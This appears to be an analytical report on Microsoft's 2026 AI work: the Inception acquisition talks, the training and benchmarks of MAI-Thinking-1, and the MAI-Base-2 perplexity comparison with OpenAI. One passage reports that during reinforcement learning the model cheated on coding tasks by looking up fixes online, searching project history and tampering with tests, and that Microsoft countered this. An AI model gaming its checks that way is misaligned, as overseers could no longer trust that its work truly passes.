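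The most optimistic evidence comes from very small models. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers 510 training runs with models of 25 million to 570 million parameters. As computation increased, models that started from random tokens improved slightly faster than other diffusion models, and the researchers thought they might eventually overtake standard language models. A 10-trillion-parameter model would be more than 17,000 times the size of the largest one tested. Trends can hold across such a large difference in size, but a company would have to risk a great deal of money to test whether this one does.

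Developers can avoid most of this cost by training a standard model and then converting it to diffusion. Google made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 using less than 10% of the original number of training tokens, and Nvidia has converted models with up to 35 billion parameters. For a company in Microsoft's position, this is the most practical way to use diffusion. Conversion can produce a fast version of a frontier model, but it doesn't help the company build the original, which will probably be better at hard problems.

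Diffusion might still help indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a very large number of answers, and Kuleshov and his colleagues argue that writing them faster would allow more training in the same time. The argument is reasonable, but laboratories usually generate these answers in large batches, and in Google's tests diffusion lost its advantage with large batches. Reinforcement learning also requires the probability that the model would write each answer, which is easy to calculate for a standard model but usually has to be estimated for a diffusion model.

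### The bids for the company

Inception had hired a bank by May 2026 to help it negotiate and wanted more than $1 billion, according to one person familiar with the startup. That was over 20 times its seed funding and well above the $650 million Microsoft had paid in the Inflection deal. Three people told Reuters that SpaceX had also courted Inception, which may have strengthened the startup's position. SpaceX bought Cursor that summer, and no SpaceX offer for Inception has become public. Microsoft was still in talks with Inception in May, but the people who described the talks warned that they might not lead to a deal.

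In November, Nvidia emerged as another potential buyer. The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* cites three people with knowledge of advanced talks between Nvidia and Inception. *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026), in the Chinese-language American newspaper 星島日報, adds that the price of at least $500 million would come with performance payments for the staff who joined Nvidia, and that Microsoft had earlier been interested in a similar deal.

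Nvidia wanted Inception's technology and researchers for Nemotron, its family of open models, which several hundred people work on. It already had diffusion versions of Nemotron. IT之家 reports that all three founders were expected to join Nvidia, and that the company might also use diffusion in robotics. The future of Mercury as a separate product was undecided.

Nvidia does not appear to have completed the purchase by early December, and neither company seems to have announced a signed agreement. The talks were unfinished when the news broke on 20 November, and neither company had responded by the next day, according to 新浪网's *英伟达洽谈收购Inception，布局物理AI，交易估值超5亿美元* (2026). 星島日報 saw little sign that Nvidia would withdraw, because the company had already spent tens of billions of dollars on Nemotron.

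### Why Microsoft may have passed

Neither Microsoft nor Inception has explained why their talks failed. Regulatory objections are an unlikely reason. Inception had dozens of business customers using its models in production and competed with much larger companies, so Microsoft would not have faced the objections it expected over Cursor.

Price is a more plausible explanation. The reported minimum from Nvidia is half of what Inception wanted in May, even though Inception had released two better models in the meantime. The performance payments could close some of the gap, but the lower figure suggests that buyers resisted the original price. Microsoft could easily have afforded $1 billion, but that was a lot to pay for a small team and a technique that others were starting to publish.

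Google's release of DiffusionGemma in June further weakened the case for buying Inception. Google let anyone use and modify the model, provided tools for adapting it, and later described its training in detail. Microsoft could study all of this for free. It could also sell Mercury without owning Inception, since Mercury was already in its catalogue.

Inception's researchers would still have been valuable, because making diffusion fast takes skill. Before the last stage of its training, DiffusionGemma wrote about 5 tokens per step, which would have made it less than twice as fast as Gemma 4. Google's team then trained it to give better answers in fewer steps, raising that to nearly 20 tokens per step. Few people have experience with this work, and Inception's founders have done it for longer than most.

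The technique may not have suited Microsoft's plans. MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model Microsoft announced in June, uses the standard design, which the company must have chosen well before the talks became public. John Langford's complaint that MAI's leaders prefer scaling known methods to testing new ones is also consistent with this. A poor fit with Microsoft's plans, together with the price, seems the best explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial.

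### What Inception could have given Microsoft

Inception could not have given Microsoft a frontier model by 2027. It had never trained one, and its researchers would have needed much of the remaining time and many of Microsoft's scarce chips to show that their method worked in much larger models.

Inception could have helped much more with small, fast models for Copilot. A coding agent often uses one strong model for difficult decisions and several others to search files, choose tools and summarise earlier work. The programmer waits for all of them. Ermon describes how Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, uses Mercury to condense long sessions. Switching to Mercury cut the delay from roughly 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%. GitHub Copilot could use a model in the same way. Voice assistants are another good fit, because callers notice even a short pause.

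Lower prices are less certain. At launch, Mercury 3 cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.35 per million output tokens. Hiner calculates that this matched GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on input and was 35% cheaper on output. But the launch price was half the standard price, at which Mercury 3 would cost twice as much as those models for input and about 30% more for output. Ermon told Hiner that the company hoped to make the discount permanent. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) also treats speed as the main attraction and price as secondary.

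Unlike Cursor's Composer, Inception's method would have complied with Suleyman's ban on distillation, because Microsoft could have converted one of its own models without using another laboratory's outputs. It can still do this by using Google's published work or hiring a few specialists. If Nvidia buys Inception and uses its methods in Nemotron, Microsoft may also be able to download the resulting models.

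## MAI-Thinking-1: the first reasoning model trained in-house

Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June 2026, twenty days after Reuters reported the talks with Inception. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this was the first one Microsoft had trained itself. The deals in the Reuters story could not have helped much, because most of the work was already done. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, says that Microsoft first used the data set to train the model in March. By then the researchers from Inflection had been at Microsoft for two years, and those from Ai2 were just arriving.

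Microsoft announced seven models that day, including a small coding model for GitHub Copilot, but MAI-Thinking-1 was the flagship. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Microsoft AI's long technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

### A trillion parameters, 35 billion at a time

MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion parameters, which Microsoft rounds to 1 trillion, and uses about 35 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts with 78 layers, which process each token one after another. In half of the layers, a single sub-network handles every token. Each of the other 39 layers contains 512 sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses 8 of them. The router works like this:

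1. When a token reaches the layer, the model represents it as a list of 6,656 numbers, which also reflect the text before it.
2. The router combines these numbers with its own parameters to give each of the 512 experts a score.
3. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores. The layer compresses the list to 3,072 numbers, so that there is less to send between chips, and passes it to those eight.
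4. The layer adds up the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and expands the sum to its original length.

As a formula, with x for the token's numbers, Eᵢ for the work of expert i and gᵢ for its weight, the result is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), summed over the eight chosen experts

The router chooses experts separately for every token in each of the 39 layers. The experts and the router learn together from the same prediction errors during pre-training, and nobody assigns the experts their subjects. If the router sent most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding those experts would slow down all the others, so Microsoft penalises uneven use during training.

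This design reduces the computation needed for each answer because generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. MAI-Thinking-1 needs roughly 70 billion operations per token, while a model that used all 962 billion parameters every time would need 1.9 trillion, almost 28 times as many. A model with only 35 billion parameters in total would need the same amount of computation as MAI-Thinking-1 but could store much less knowledge. The reduction is especially useful in a reasoning model, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

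Microsoft also adapted the model to its own Maia 200 chips. Microsoft AI reports that they generate over 40% more tokens than Nvidia's GB200 chips for the same power.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

Microsoft trained the base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens in the main stage of pre-training. More than half were code, and another fifth came from mathematics, science and engineering. Microsoft had more web text than it needed but only about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, so it used the mathematics about five times.

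At roughly six operations per parameter per token, this stage took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Microsoft ran it on 8,192 GB200 chips at a single site. It lost 51 hours, or 10% of the total, to faults, slowdowns and repeated work, so the run must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. Microsoft then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, 90% of them code, mathematics and science, and gradually lengthened the passages until the model could handle about 262,000 tokens at once, roughly a 600-page document.

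For post-training, Microsoft made three specialists from the base model. One learned mathematics, science and competitive programming, another learned to write software and use tools as an agent, and the third learned to be helpful and safe. All three learned by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 128 answers to a problem, and a grader gave each answer a reward R. Software then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

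Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of R) ÷ standard deviation of R

Training made the tokens in an answer more likely if A was positive and less likely if A was negative. A problem that the model always or never solves is useless for training, because all its answers get the same reward. Microsoft therefore tested each problem 16 times first and dropped it if the success rate was below 5% or above 80%.

Training the software specialist required problems whose solutions a computer could check. Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on GitHub, and selected 4.87 million that fixed a documented issue and came with tests. An AI agent then tried to rebuild each project as it had been before the change. Only 265,617 of the rebuilt versions worked reliably enough to use. The model found ways to cheat even on those, by looking up the original fix online, searching the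 project's history for it, and tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before grading.

Finally, Microsoft produced MAI-Thinking-1 by training a single model on successful answers from all three specialists, then giving it a short further round of reinforcement learning.

### The hill-climbing machine

Microsoft seemed at least as proud of this process as of the model. Suleyman called it a "hill-climbing machine", meaning an organisation that keeps improving its models as it gets more computing power, better data and better tests. In computer science, hill climbing is a simple search method in which a program makes a small change, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats. Microsoft applies this method to everything that goes into a model, from the mix of data to the design of the router.

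Because improvements can fade as models grow, Microsoft trains a "ladder" of models, from 365 million active parameters to 35.6 billion, and fits a curve to the results:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the model's prediction error and C is the computation spent on training. A and α describe how the error falls as computation grows, and E is the error that no amount of computation would remove. To judge a new idea, researchers train a model with it, note the error, and use the curve to work out how much computation the old design would have needed to reach the same error. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the computation the new model used. A gain of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more computation. Microsoft looks for changes whose gain lasts as the models get larger.

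Microsoft had good reason to be this careful, because results from small models had misled it in an earlier generation. It had compared a data mix rich in science with one that was about half code. In small models, the science mix gave better results on a science test, as expected. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, using about 20 trillion tokens. Halfway through, the code mix overtook the science mix on the same test. Microsoft suspects that two repetitive sources had helped the small models, but that the large ones had little more to learn from them. By the usual rule of thumb, the two runs together took almost 90% as much computation as the main run of MAI-Base-1, a large amount for a company short of chips to use on a comparison.

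The method produced steady progress. Microsoft estimates that its second-generation design would have needed 69% more computation to match MAI-Base-1's design. In reading notes on the technical report, jianyuh (2026) found this strict, measured process as striking as the benchmark scores.

However, hill climbing is known to have a weakness. Small, measured improvements can get stuck because they may never lead to a very different design that performs well only after a lot of work. John Langford made a similar complaint about MAI's leaders when his research group broke up. The ladder is a fair way to test an unusual idea, but someone has to decide to allocate chips to it. The result also depends on what Microsoft measures. In the score it used to choose the data for MAI-Base-1, coding counted for half and languages other than English for only 5%.

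### Training without a teacher

Suleyman's ban on distillation shaped the reinforcement learning most. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) justifies the ban by arguing that a model trained to imitate another is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts badly to new situations. Microsoft gives no experimental evidence for this, and Cursor did very well with a model it had built on another company's. The ban is more convincing as a way to become independent. A company that learns from a competitor's model needs the competitor to keep releasing better ones, and it may never learn to produce the copied abilities itself.

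Microsoft had not trained MAI-Base-1 on examples of another model's reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so it had to develop the model's reasoning through trial and error over thousands of training steps. Some early runs collapsed because of tiny numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GB300 chips, 4,096 of them only to generate answers.

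When a training run collapsed, Microsoft recovered using what it calls self-distillation. It collected good answers from the failed run, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them and continued from there. This distillation does not break Suleyman's rule because the teacher is Microsoft's own model. The same method let Microsoft begin reinforcement learning on older base models and transfer the progress to newer ones. That helps explain how it could announce a finished model about three months after it began training on the final data.

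Microsoft AI concedes that distillation is faster, though it does not estimate how much time it lost to the ban. In its own experiments, about a million worked answers were enough to bring a fresh base model up to the level of the model that produced them. With a million answers from a leading Claude or GPT model, Microsoft could probably have skipped much of the early training. The lost time matters a lot for a company with a 2027 target, but Microsoft should not lose as much again, because its next model can learn from MAI-Thinking-1.

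The ban seems to have held, with a few qualifications. Microsoft used conversations from the consumer version of Copilot, which relied on OpenAI's models. According to the Microsoft data summary, it used only the users' messages for post-training and had its own models write the answers to imitate. It also tried to filter AI-written text out of its web data, though some must have remained. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, points out that Microsoft used Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to help find duplicate documents and judge the quality of code. Those jobs influenced which text Microsoft kept but did not involve writing any of it.

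Suleyman's claim that Microsoft built every component itself goes too far. MAI-Base-1 splits text into tokens with a scheme published by OpenAI, which Microsoft kept for convenience even though its own versions sometimes worked better. The software that ran the model during reinforcement learning was based on the open-source project SGLang. Microsoft cites research by Hajishirzi and others from Ai2, published shortly before they joined the company, for its cap on how often to repeat a data source. Most laboratories borrow like this, and none of this borrowing would leave Microsoft dependent on a competitor's next model.

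### How clean the data was

Microsoft's claims about its data were less accurate. At launch it described the data as "clean and commercially licensed", according to Willison's (2026) notes from the event. Willison at first hoped that this might be a useful model trained without an unlicensed copy of the web, but he corrected himself after reading the technical report. Microsoft had crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion after a first round of filtering. It had also used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

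By 8 June the announcement no longer included the claim about commercial licences and described the data as "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade". Microsoft pays for some of its data and excludes websites that opt out of its crawling. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* concludes that the company does what its competitors do and is probably relying on fair use, an American legal doctrine. Courts are still deciding how that doctrine applies to AI.

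Suleyman's rule against "unlicensed or opaque data" is much looser than it sounds. It would not have stopped Microsoft from using a startup's web data, as long as the startup could show where the data came from. The ban on distillation was stricter.

### The tests Microsoft reported

Microsoft's main comparison with a competitor was against Claude Sonnet 4.6, part of Anthropic's mid-range line of models, below the more expensive Opus. Raters supplied by Surge AI, a data-labelling company, saw answers from MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet side by side without knowing which was which. They checked both for problems and gave an overall preference. Microsoft chose 1,276 tasks in English, some written by experts and others taken from Copilot conversations. Most were everyday requests such as open questions, advice, writing and summaries, and 30% involved more than one exchange.

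The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 49% of comparisons and Sonnet in 45%, and called the rest ties. If each task counts once, a gap of that size could fairly easily be luck. Microsoft's preferred measure also counts how strongly the raters felt. On that measure, which runs from −1.5 to 1.5, MAI-Thinking-1 led by 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.06. Against Claude Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of comparisons and lost 52%.

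MAI-Thinking-1 had a small lead over Sonnet 4.6 because raters found it more concise and preferred its tone. They found no clear difference in accuracy, completeness or following instructions. Microsoft had trained the model with a style guide that discouraged padding and flattery, and had used Copilot conversations in both the training and the test, so the model should have done well on this test. The results support the modest conclusion that people found MAI-Thinking-1 about as helpful as Sonnet 4.6 for ordinary office and personal requests.

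Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 on the public benchmarks itself and took most of its competitors' scores from their own publications. The table gives some of the results, in percent. A dash means Microsoft listed no score.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – | 93.1 |
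| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5 | – | – | – | 96.4 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 46.4 |

AIME is an American competition for strong secondary school students, with 30 problems a year split across two papers. On the 2025 problems, MAI-Thinking-1 led Sonnet by less than half a problem. Its 2026 score is better evidence, because Microsoft had used the 2025 problems to track progress during training and had collected its web pages before the 2026 competition. That score, 94.5%, is still excellent, but many models did about as well by then, so AIME could no longer show which were best.

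SWE-Bench Pro gives an agent a real software project and a problem to fix, then runs tests on the changed code. Microsoft advertised that MAI-Thinking-1 was "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6, and their scores are within a point of each other, but every other model Microsoft listed a score for did better. The comparison is rough because each company runs the test with its own tools and settings. MAI-Thinking-1 did much worse on Terminal-Bench, even though Microsoft ignored the time limits. Microsoft explained that it had not trained the model on tasks of that kind.

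Microsoft also tested the model's safety and found that attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers succeeded about as often as with Claude and GPT-5.4. For this release, Microsoft did not run structured tests of whether the model could give dangerous help, for example with weapons.

Outsiders could do little to check these claims in June because only selected customers had access to the model. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) noted that the claims still needed neutral replication. Microsoft released the model as a public preview in August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). The preview probably differed slightly from the June version, since the data summary from the same day mentions training data collected as late as July.

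### How far it was from the frontier

Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, calls the model "frontier-class" in its tier, a weaker claim than calling it a frontier model. The technical report is more candid, stating that the model "does not lead the field".

Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 with older models, which made the gap look smaller than it was. Anthropic had already released two newer versions of Opus, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. On 7 June, Claude Opus 4.8 led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, with 61.4 points, and GPT-5.5 had 60.2, according to a copy in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). A copy from a week earlier, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), gives Kimi K2.6 54 points. MAI-Thinking-1 scored lower than Kimi on all seven tests where Microsoft listed both, so it would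 probably have scored below 54 on the index. By comparison, Anthropic had gained only about four points between its last two versions of Opus.

The comparison with Kimi also weakens the claim that MAI-Thinking-1 was among the strongest models of its size. Kimi K2.5, the previous version, which Cursor used to make Composer 2, has almost the same total and active parameter counts as MAI-Thinking-1. In software work, MAI-Thinking-1 was about level with DeepSeek V3.2, an open Chinese model from 2025, which puts it at least five months behind the best open models.

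The base model was closer to its competitors. Microsoft compared how well MAI-Base-1 and several open base models predicted unseen text, using private tests of code, science, mathematics and general questions. It measured errors in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. MAI-Base-1 did better than an earlier Kimi base model on all four tests and lost only to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 1.6 times as large. Microsoft designed the tests and could not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but the results suggest that much of the finished model's weakness came from post-training, especially for agents. Microsoft had far less experience with post-training than with pre-training, and it can improve the former without repeating the latter.

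MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore much better evidence of the team's ability than MAI-1-preview was. The team kept thousands of chips working together for three weeks without having to adjust the training settings, and then taught a model to reason without a competitor's help. This took a modest increase in computing power. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s, compared with 15,000 for MAI-1-preview. But the model had only a tenth of the parameters that Reuters reported for the largest models in development, and Microsoft had yet to show that its methods would work at a larger scale. It next tried them on MAI-Base-2, which has almost three times as many parameters as MAI-Thinking-1.

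## MAI-Base-2: how close Microsoft is to the frontier

On 15 October 2026, in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*, Microsoft AI (2026) announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft intends as the foundation for its next generation of models. The model has 2.8 trillion total parameters, almost three times as many as MAI-Base-1 but little more than a quarter of the 10 trillion that Reuters reported for the largest models in development. The same day, Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship that summer. In November, he published a score that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's own.

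### The training run

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September, according to a French news report, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, three and a half times as many as the main run of MAI-Base-1.

The computation can be estimated from the earlier run, in which each chip averaged about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, including the time lost to faults. At the same rate, MAI-Base-2 took

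14.6 million × 1.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, this much compute would train a model with 80 billion active parameters on about 46 trillion tokens, compared with 30 trillion for MAI-Base-1. Microsoft probably got more out of each chip this time, so the real compute and token figures could be up to 45% higher.

Much of that improvement came from the expert layers. Microsoft changed how it managed memory and divided the work between experts, which raised the share of the chips' capacity that these layers used from 24% to 35%. This made it practical to use experts in every layer, instead of in half of them as in MAI-Base-1.

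Microsoft also changed the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to shift each parameter after a prediction error. The usual choice, AdamW, treats each parameter separately. Muon, a newer method, treats a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the changes so that a few strong patterns in the errors do not dominate the update. Muon needs the complete grid, which in a large model is spread over many chips, so Microsoft had to adapt the method to limit the traffic between them. Outside researchers had already published Muon, so this is the kind of work John Langford described when he complained that MAI's leaders prefer refining known methods, though here that approach seems to have worked.

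### What the efficiency claims mean

Microsoft says that MAI-Base-2 is 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficient as MAI-Base-1, depending on the test, meaning that the old design would have needed that many times as much computation to do equally well. Computation is counted in operations, regardless of how fast the chips perform them, so the gain from using the chips better is additional. Microsoft had estimated the gain from its previous change of design at only 1.69 times.

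Microsoft used part of the new efficiency gain to build a larger model instead of a cheaper one. If MAI-Base-2 used at least 3.5 times as much computation as MAI-Base-1, and used it at least 6.3 times as efficiently, MAI-Base-1's design would have needed at least 22 times its original computation to match it.

MAI-Base-2 also beat every open model Microsoft tried on its private test sets, including models from Kimi, Qwen, MiMo and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had been ahead of MAI-Base-1. Microsoft says MAI-Base-2 needs between 4.2 and 12.3 times fewer operations to match DeepSeek's results.

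Suleyman told staff that the model needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's computation, the figure in that range most favorable to Microsoft. Some reports took him to mean that the whole training run used a twelfth as much. This can hardly be right, because he also said that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power OpenAI needed for its model. If both figures were for total computation, DeepSeek would have used three times as much as OpenAI. Microsoft's published claim is about how much computation it takes to reach a given score, and MAI-Base-2's final score was well above DeepSeek's.

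The larger model will cost more to run. It has 80 billion active parameters, so it needs about 160 billion operations to generate a token, more than twice as many as MAI-Thinking-1.

### How log-perplexity works

Base models cannot take most of the tests that people use for finished products, because they do not reliably follow instructions. Developers instead measure how well they predict text they have not seen. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign:

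log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. Their logarithms, with the sign reversed, are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.80. The average would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%. Converting 0.80 back to a probability gives 45%, the geometric mean of the three. This is lower than their ordinary average of 53% because the logarithm heavily penalises giving a correct token a low probability.

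Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that intelligence comes from training a very good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that most AI techniques only harness that intelligence, so progress on the predictor should be tracked. He proposed that developers compare log-perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own results, although he conceded that they would show competitors where the company stood.

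Suleyman replied the same day with scores for both of Microsoft's base models, measured on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, quotes the reply, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. The table combines the two, and its last column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token.

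| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small, but they accumulate over a long text. GPT-4 and MAI-Base-2 differ by 0.091 per token, or 9.1 over a passage of 100 tokens. MAI-Base-2 would therefore typically assign the correct passage a probability about 9,000 times as high as GPT-4 would.

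Scores are comparable only if the models split text into tokens in the same way. If one model divides a file into 250 tokens and scores an average of 0.82 per token, its total is 205. Another model might predict the same file equally well but use longer tokens, and so need only 200. Its score would be 205 ÷ 200, or about 1.03, which looks much worse. Microsoft had kept OpenAI's published scheme for MAI-Base-1 out of convenience, which avoided this problem and let Suleyman say that the new numbers were directly comparable. For comparisons with other laboratories, he suggested bits per byte, which Microsoft had used for MAI-Base-1 in June.

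OpenAI's historical scores may have the same problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is not clear that the published scores correct for this. The comparison between MAI-Base-2 and GPT-4 is therefore rougher than the one with OpenAI's recent models.

### Did Microsoft beat OpenAI's base model?

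Suleyman made his boldest comparison at a staff meeting on the day Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2. He said it was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, code-named Spud, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) relays these remarks from a Business Insider report. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

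Suleyman said that his comparison used technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models, and that Microsoft had tested the models privately. Microsoft was in a good position to do both because its contract gives it access to the models' architecture and weights, whereas most companies could only guess how much compute a competitor used for training. If Suleyman was right about the compute, OpenAI used roughly 10²⁶ operations to train Spud.

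In November he was more modest, and described MAI-Base-2's score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test as "in the same ballpark" as that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. The wording suggests that MAI-Base-2 scored slightly lower, since he would surely have said so if it had scored higher.

Both statements could still be true, because the results depend on the text used for testing. OpenAI's test data comes from its own codebase, and its models may have trained on similar code from the same engineers, which would help them even if they had never seen the test files. Microsoft may have used a wider range of material in its private tests. Still, a test of code should not put Microsoft at a great disadvantage, since more than half of MAI-Base-1's main training data was code. The safest conclusion is that the two companies' models are roughly equal.

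Matching Spud with a quarter of the computing power would still be a very good result. It would mean that Microsoft's methods in August were well ahead of those OpenAI used for Spud, only a few months after Microsoft released a base model that performed worse than DeepSeek's.

But OpenAI had finished pre-training Spud in March, according to the newsletter article *The Sol Also Rises*, about six months before Microsoft finished MAI-Base-2. The article also suggests that OpenAI had to keep Spud small enough to run on very fast chips from Cerebras, with which it had signed a large deal in January. If so, OpenAI could have made a better base model at the time, and Spud was easier to match.

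OpenAI's models have improved quickly since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it himself. OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

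At the faster rate, OpenAI improves by 0.059 in about four and a half months. Microsoft's two base models also differ by 0.059, and it announced them four and a half months apart. MAI-Base-1 must have been ready some time before its announcement, so Microsoft's real pace was probably a little slower. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that Microsoft was closing the gap in pre-training. It seems to have kept pace, or nearly did, with OpenAI, which was improving seven times as fast as it used to.

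MAI-Base-2 is the same 0.059 behind the OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics. Microsoft would therefore have to improve by the same amount again to reach a level that OpenAI had passed by November.

### Why a good base model may not become a leading product

Log-perplexity can be a poor guide to how capable a product is, as OpenAI's models show. Mowshowitz points out that their scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training and teaching models to reason. GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 also have similar scores.

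Raschka's breakdown of what each part of a system contributes explains this. Pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software that connects it to tools and files, lets it apply what it knows. Log-perplexity measures only the contribution of pre-training. It does not capture reasoning, because, as OpenAI notes in its post, a model does not lower its score by writing out its reasoning before answering.

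The measure therefore understated progress for a long time, and it could now overstate Microsoft's. MAI-Thinking-1 was weakest at work that depends on post-training, especially using a computer's command line as an agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent years collecting tasks, building environments and learning what goes wrong in post-training, so a lab with an equally good base model but less of that experience should expect a weaker product.

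Still, a better base model is useful regardless of how it is trained later. It can solve more of the hard problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from. Raschka also finds that log-perplexity still tracks how good people think the finished models are. Microsoft has shown that it can produce the base model, which is the expensive part, and it can repeat the post-training several times on the same base.

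Mowshowitz calls the measure highly useful but objects that it is missing "at least half the picture" because it covers only pre-training, an objection that applies directly to Microsoft's claim. Gaming is a less serious concern. A developer can lower its score by training on text that resembles the test, but Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 two months before OpenAI proposed the measure, and had no obvious reason to prepare for a test of OpenAI's code. Gaming could become a greater concern if the score became a target. Suleyman has promised to keep reporting Microsoft's pre-training progress on a common test set, and Faisal says Microsoft's laboratory was the first to respond to OpenAI in this way. Future scores will be most informative if the test text stays secret and covers more than one company's code.

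### From base model to product

When Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, it said that post-training had begun but gave no release date, price or public benchmark results (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). It also said it planned to "license our model weights to trusted partners" through Foundry, its service for businesses that build with AI models. This would give selected companies more control than they usually get over a leading American model, without making the weights public.

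Microsoft was still training the model with reinforcement learning in late November. Times of Oman's *Microsoft steps up efforts to build advanced AI models* (2026) describes Rocket, the software Microsoft built for this training. Rocket can keep a training run going for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The run continues without restarting if some hardware fails, and Microsoft can add or remove chips during the run. Rocket also keeps calculations consistent between the software that generates the model's answers and the software that trains the model on them. Small differences between the two had ruined some early runs of MAI-Thinking-1, and Microsoft says such differences compound over long runs.

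Microsoft was again training without distillation from other companies' models. It said its model had recently passed Claude Opus 4.8 on an aggregate reasoning benchmark, which combines public and private tests, and was on course to pass GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks. Opus 4.8 had led the Artificial Analysis index in early June. So in late November, Microsoft's unfinished model was about as good at reasoning as the best public models had been nearly six months earlier, roughly the same delay as between Spud and MAI-Base-2.

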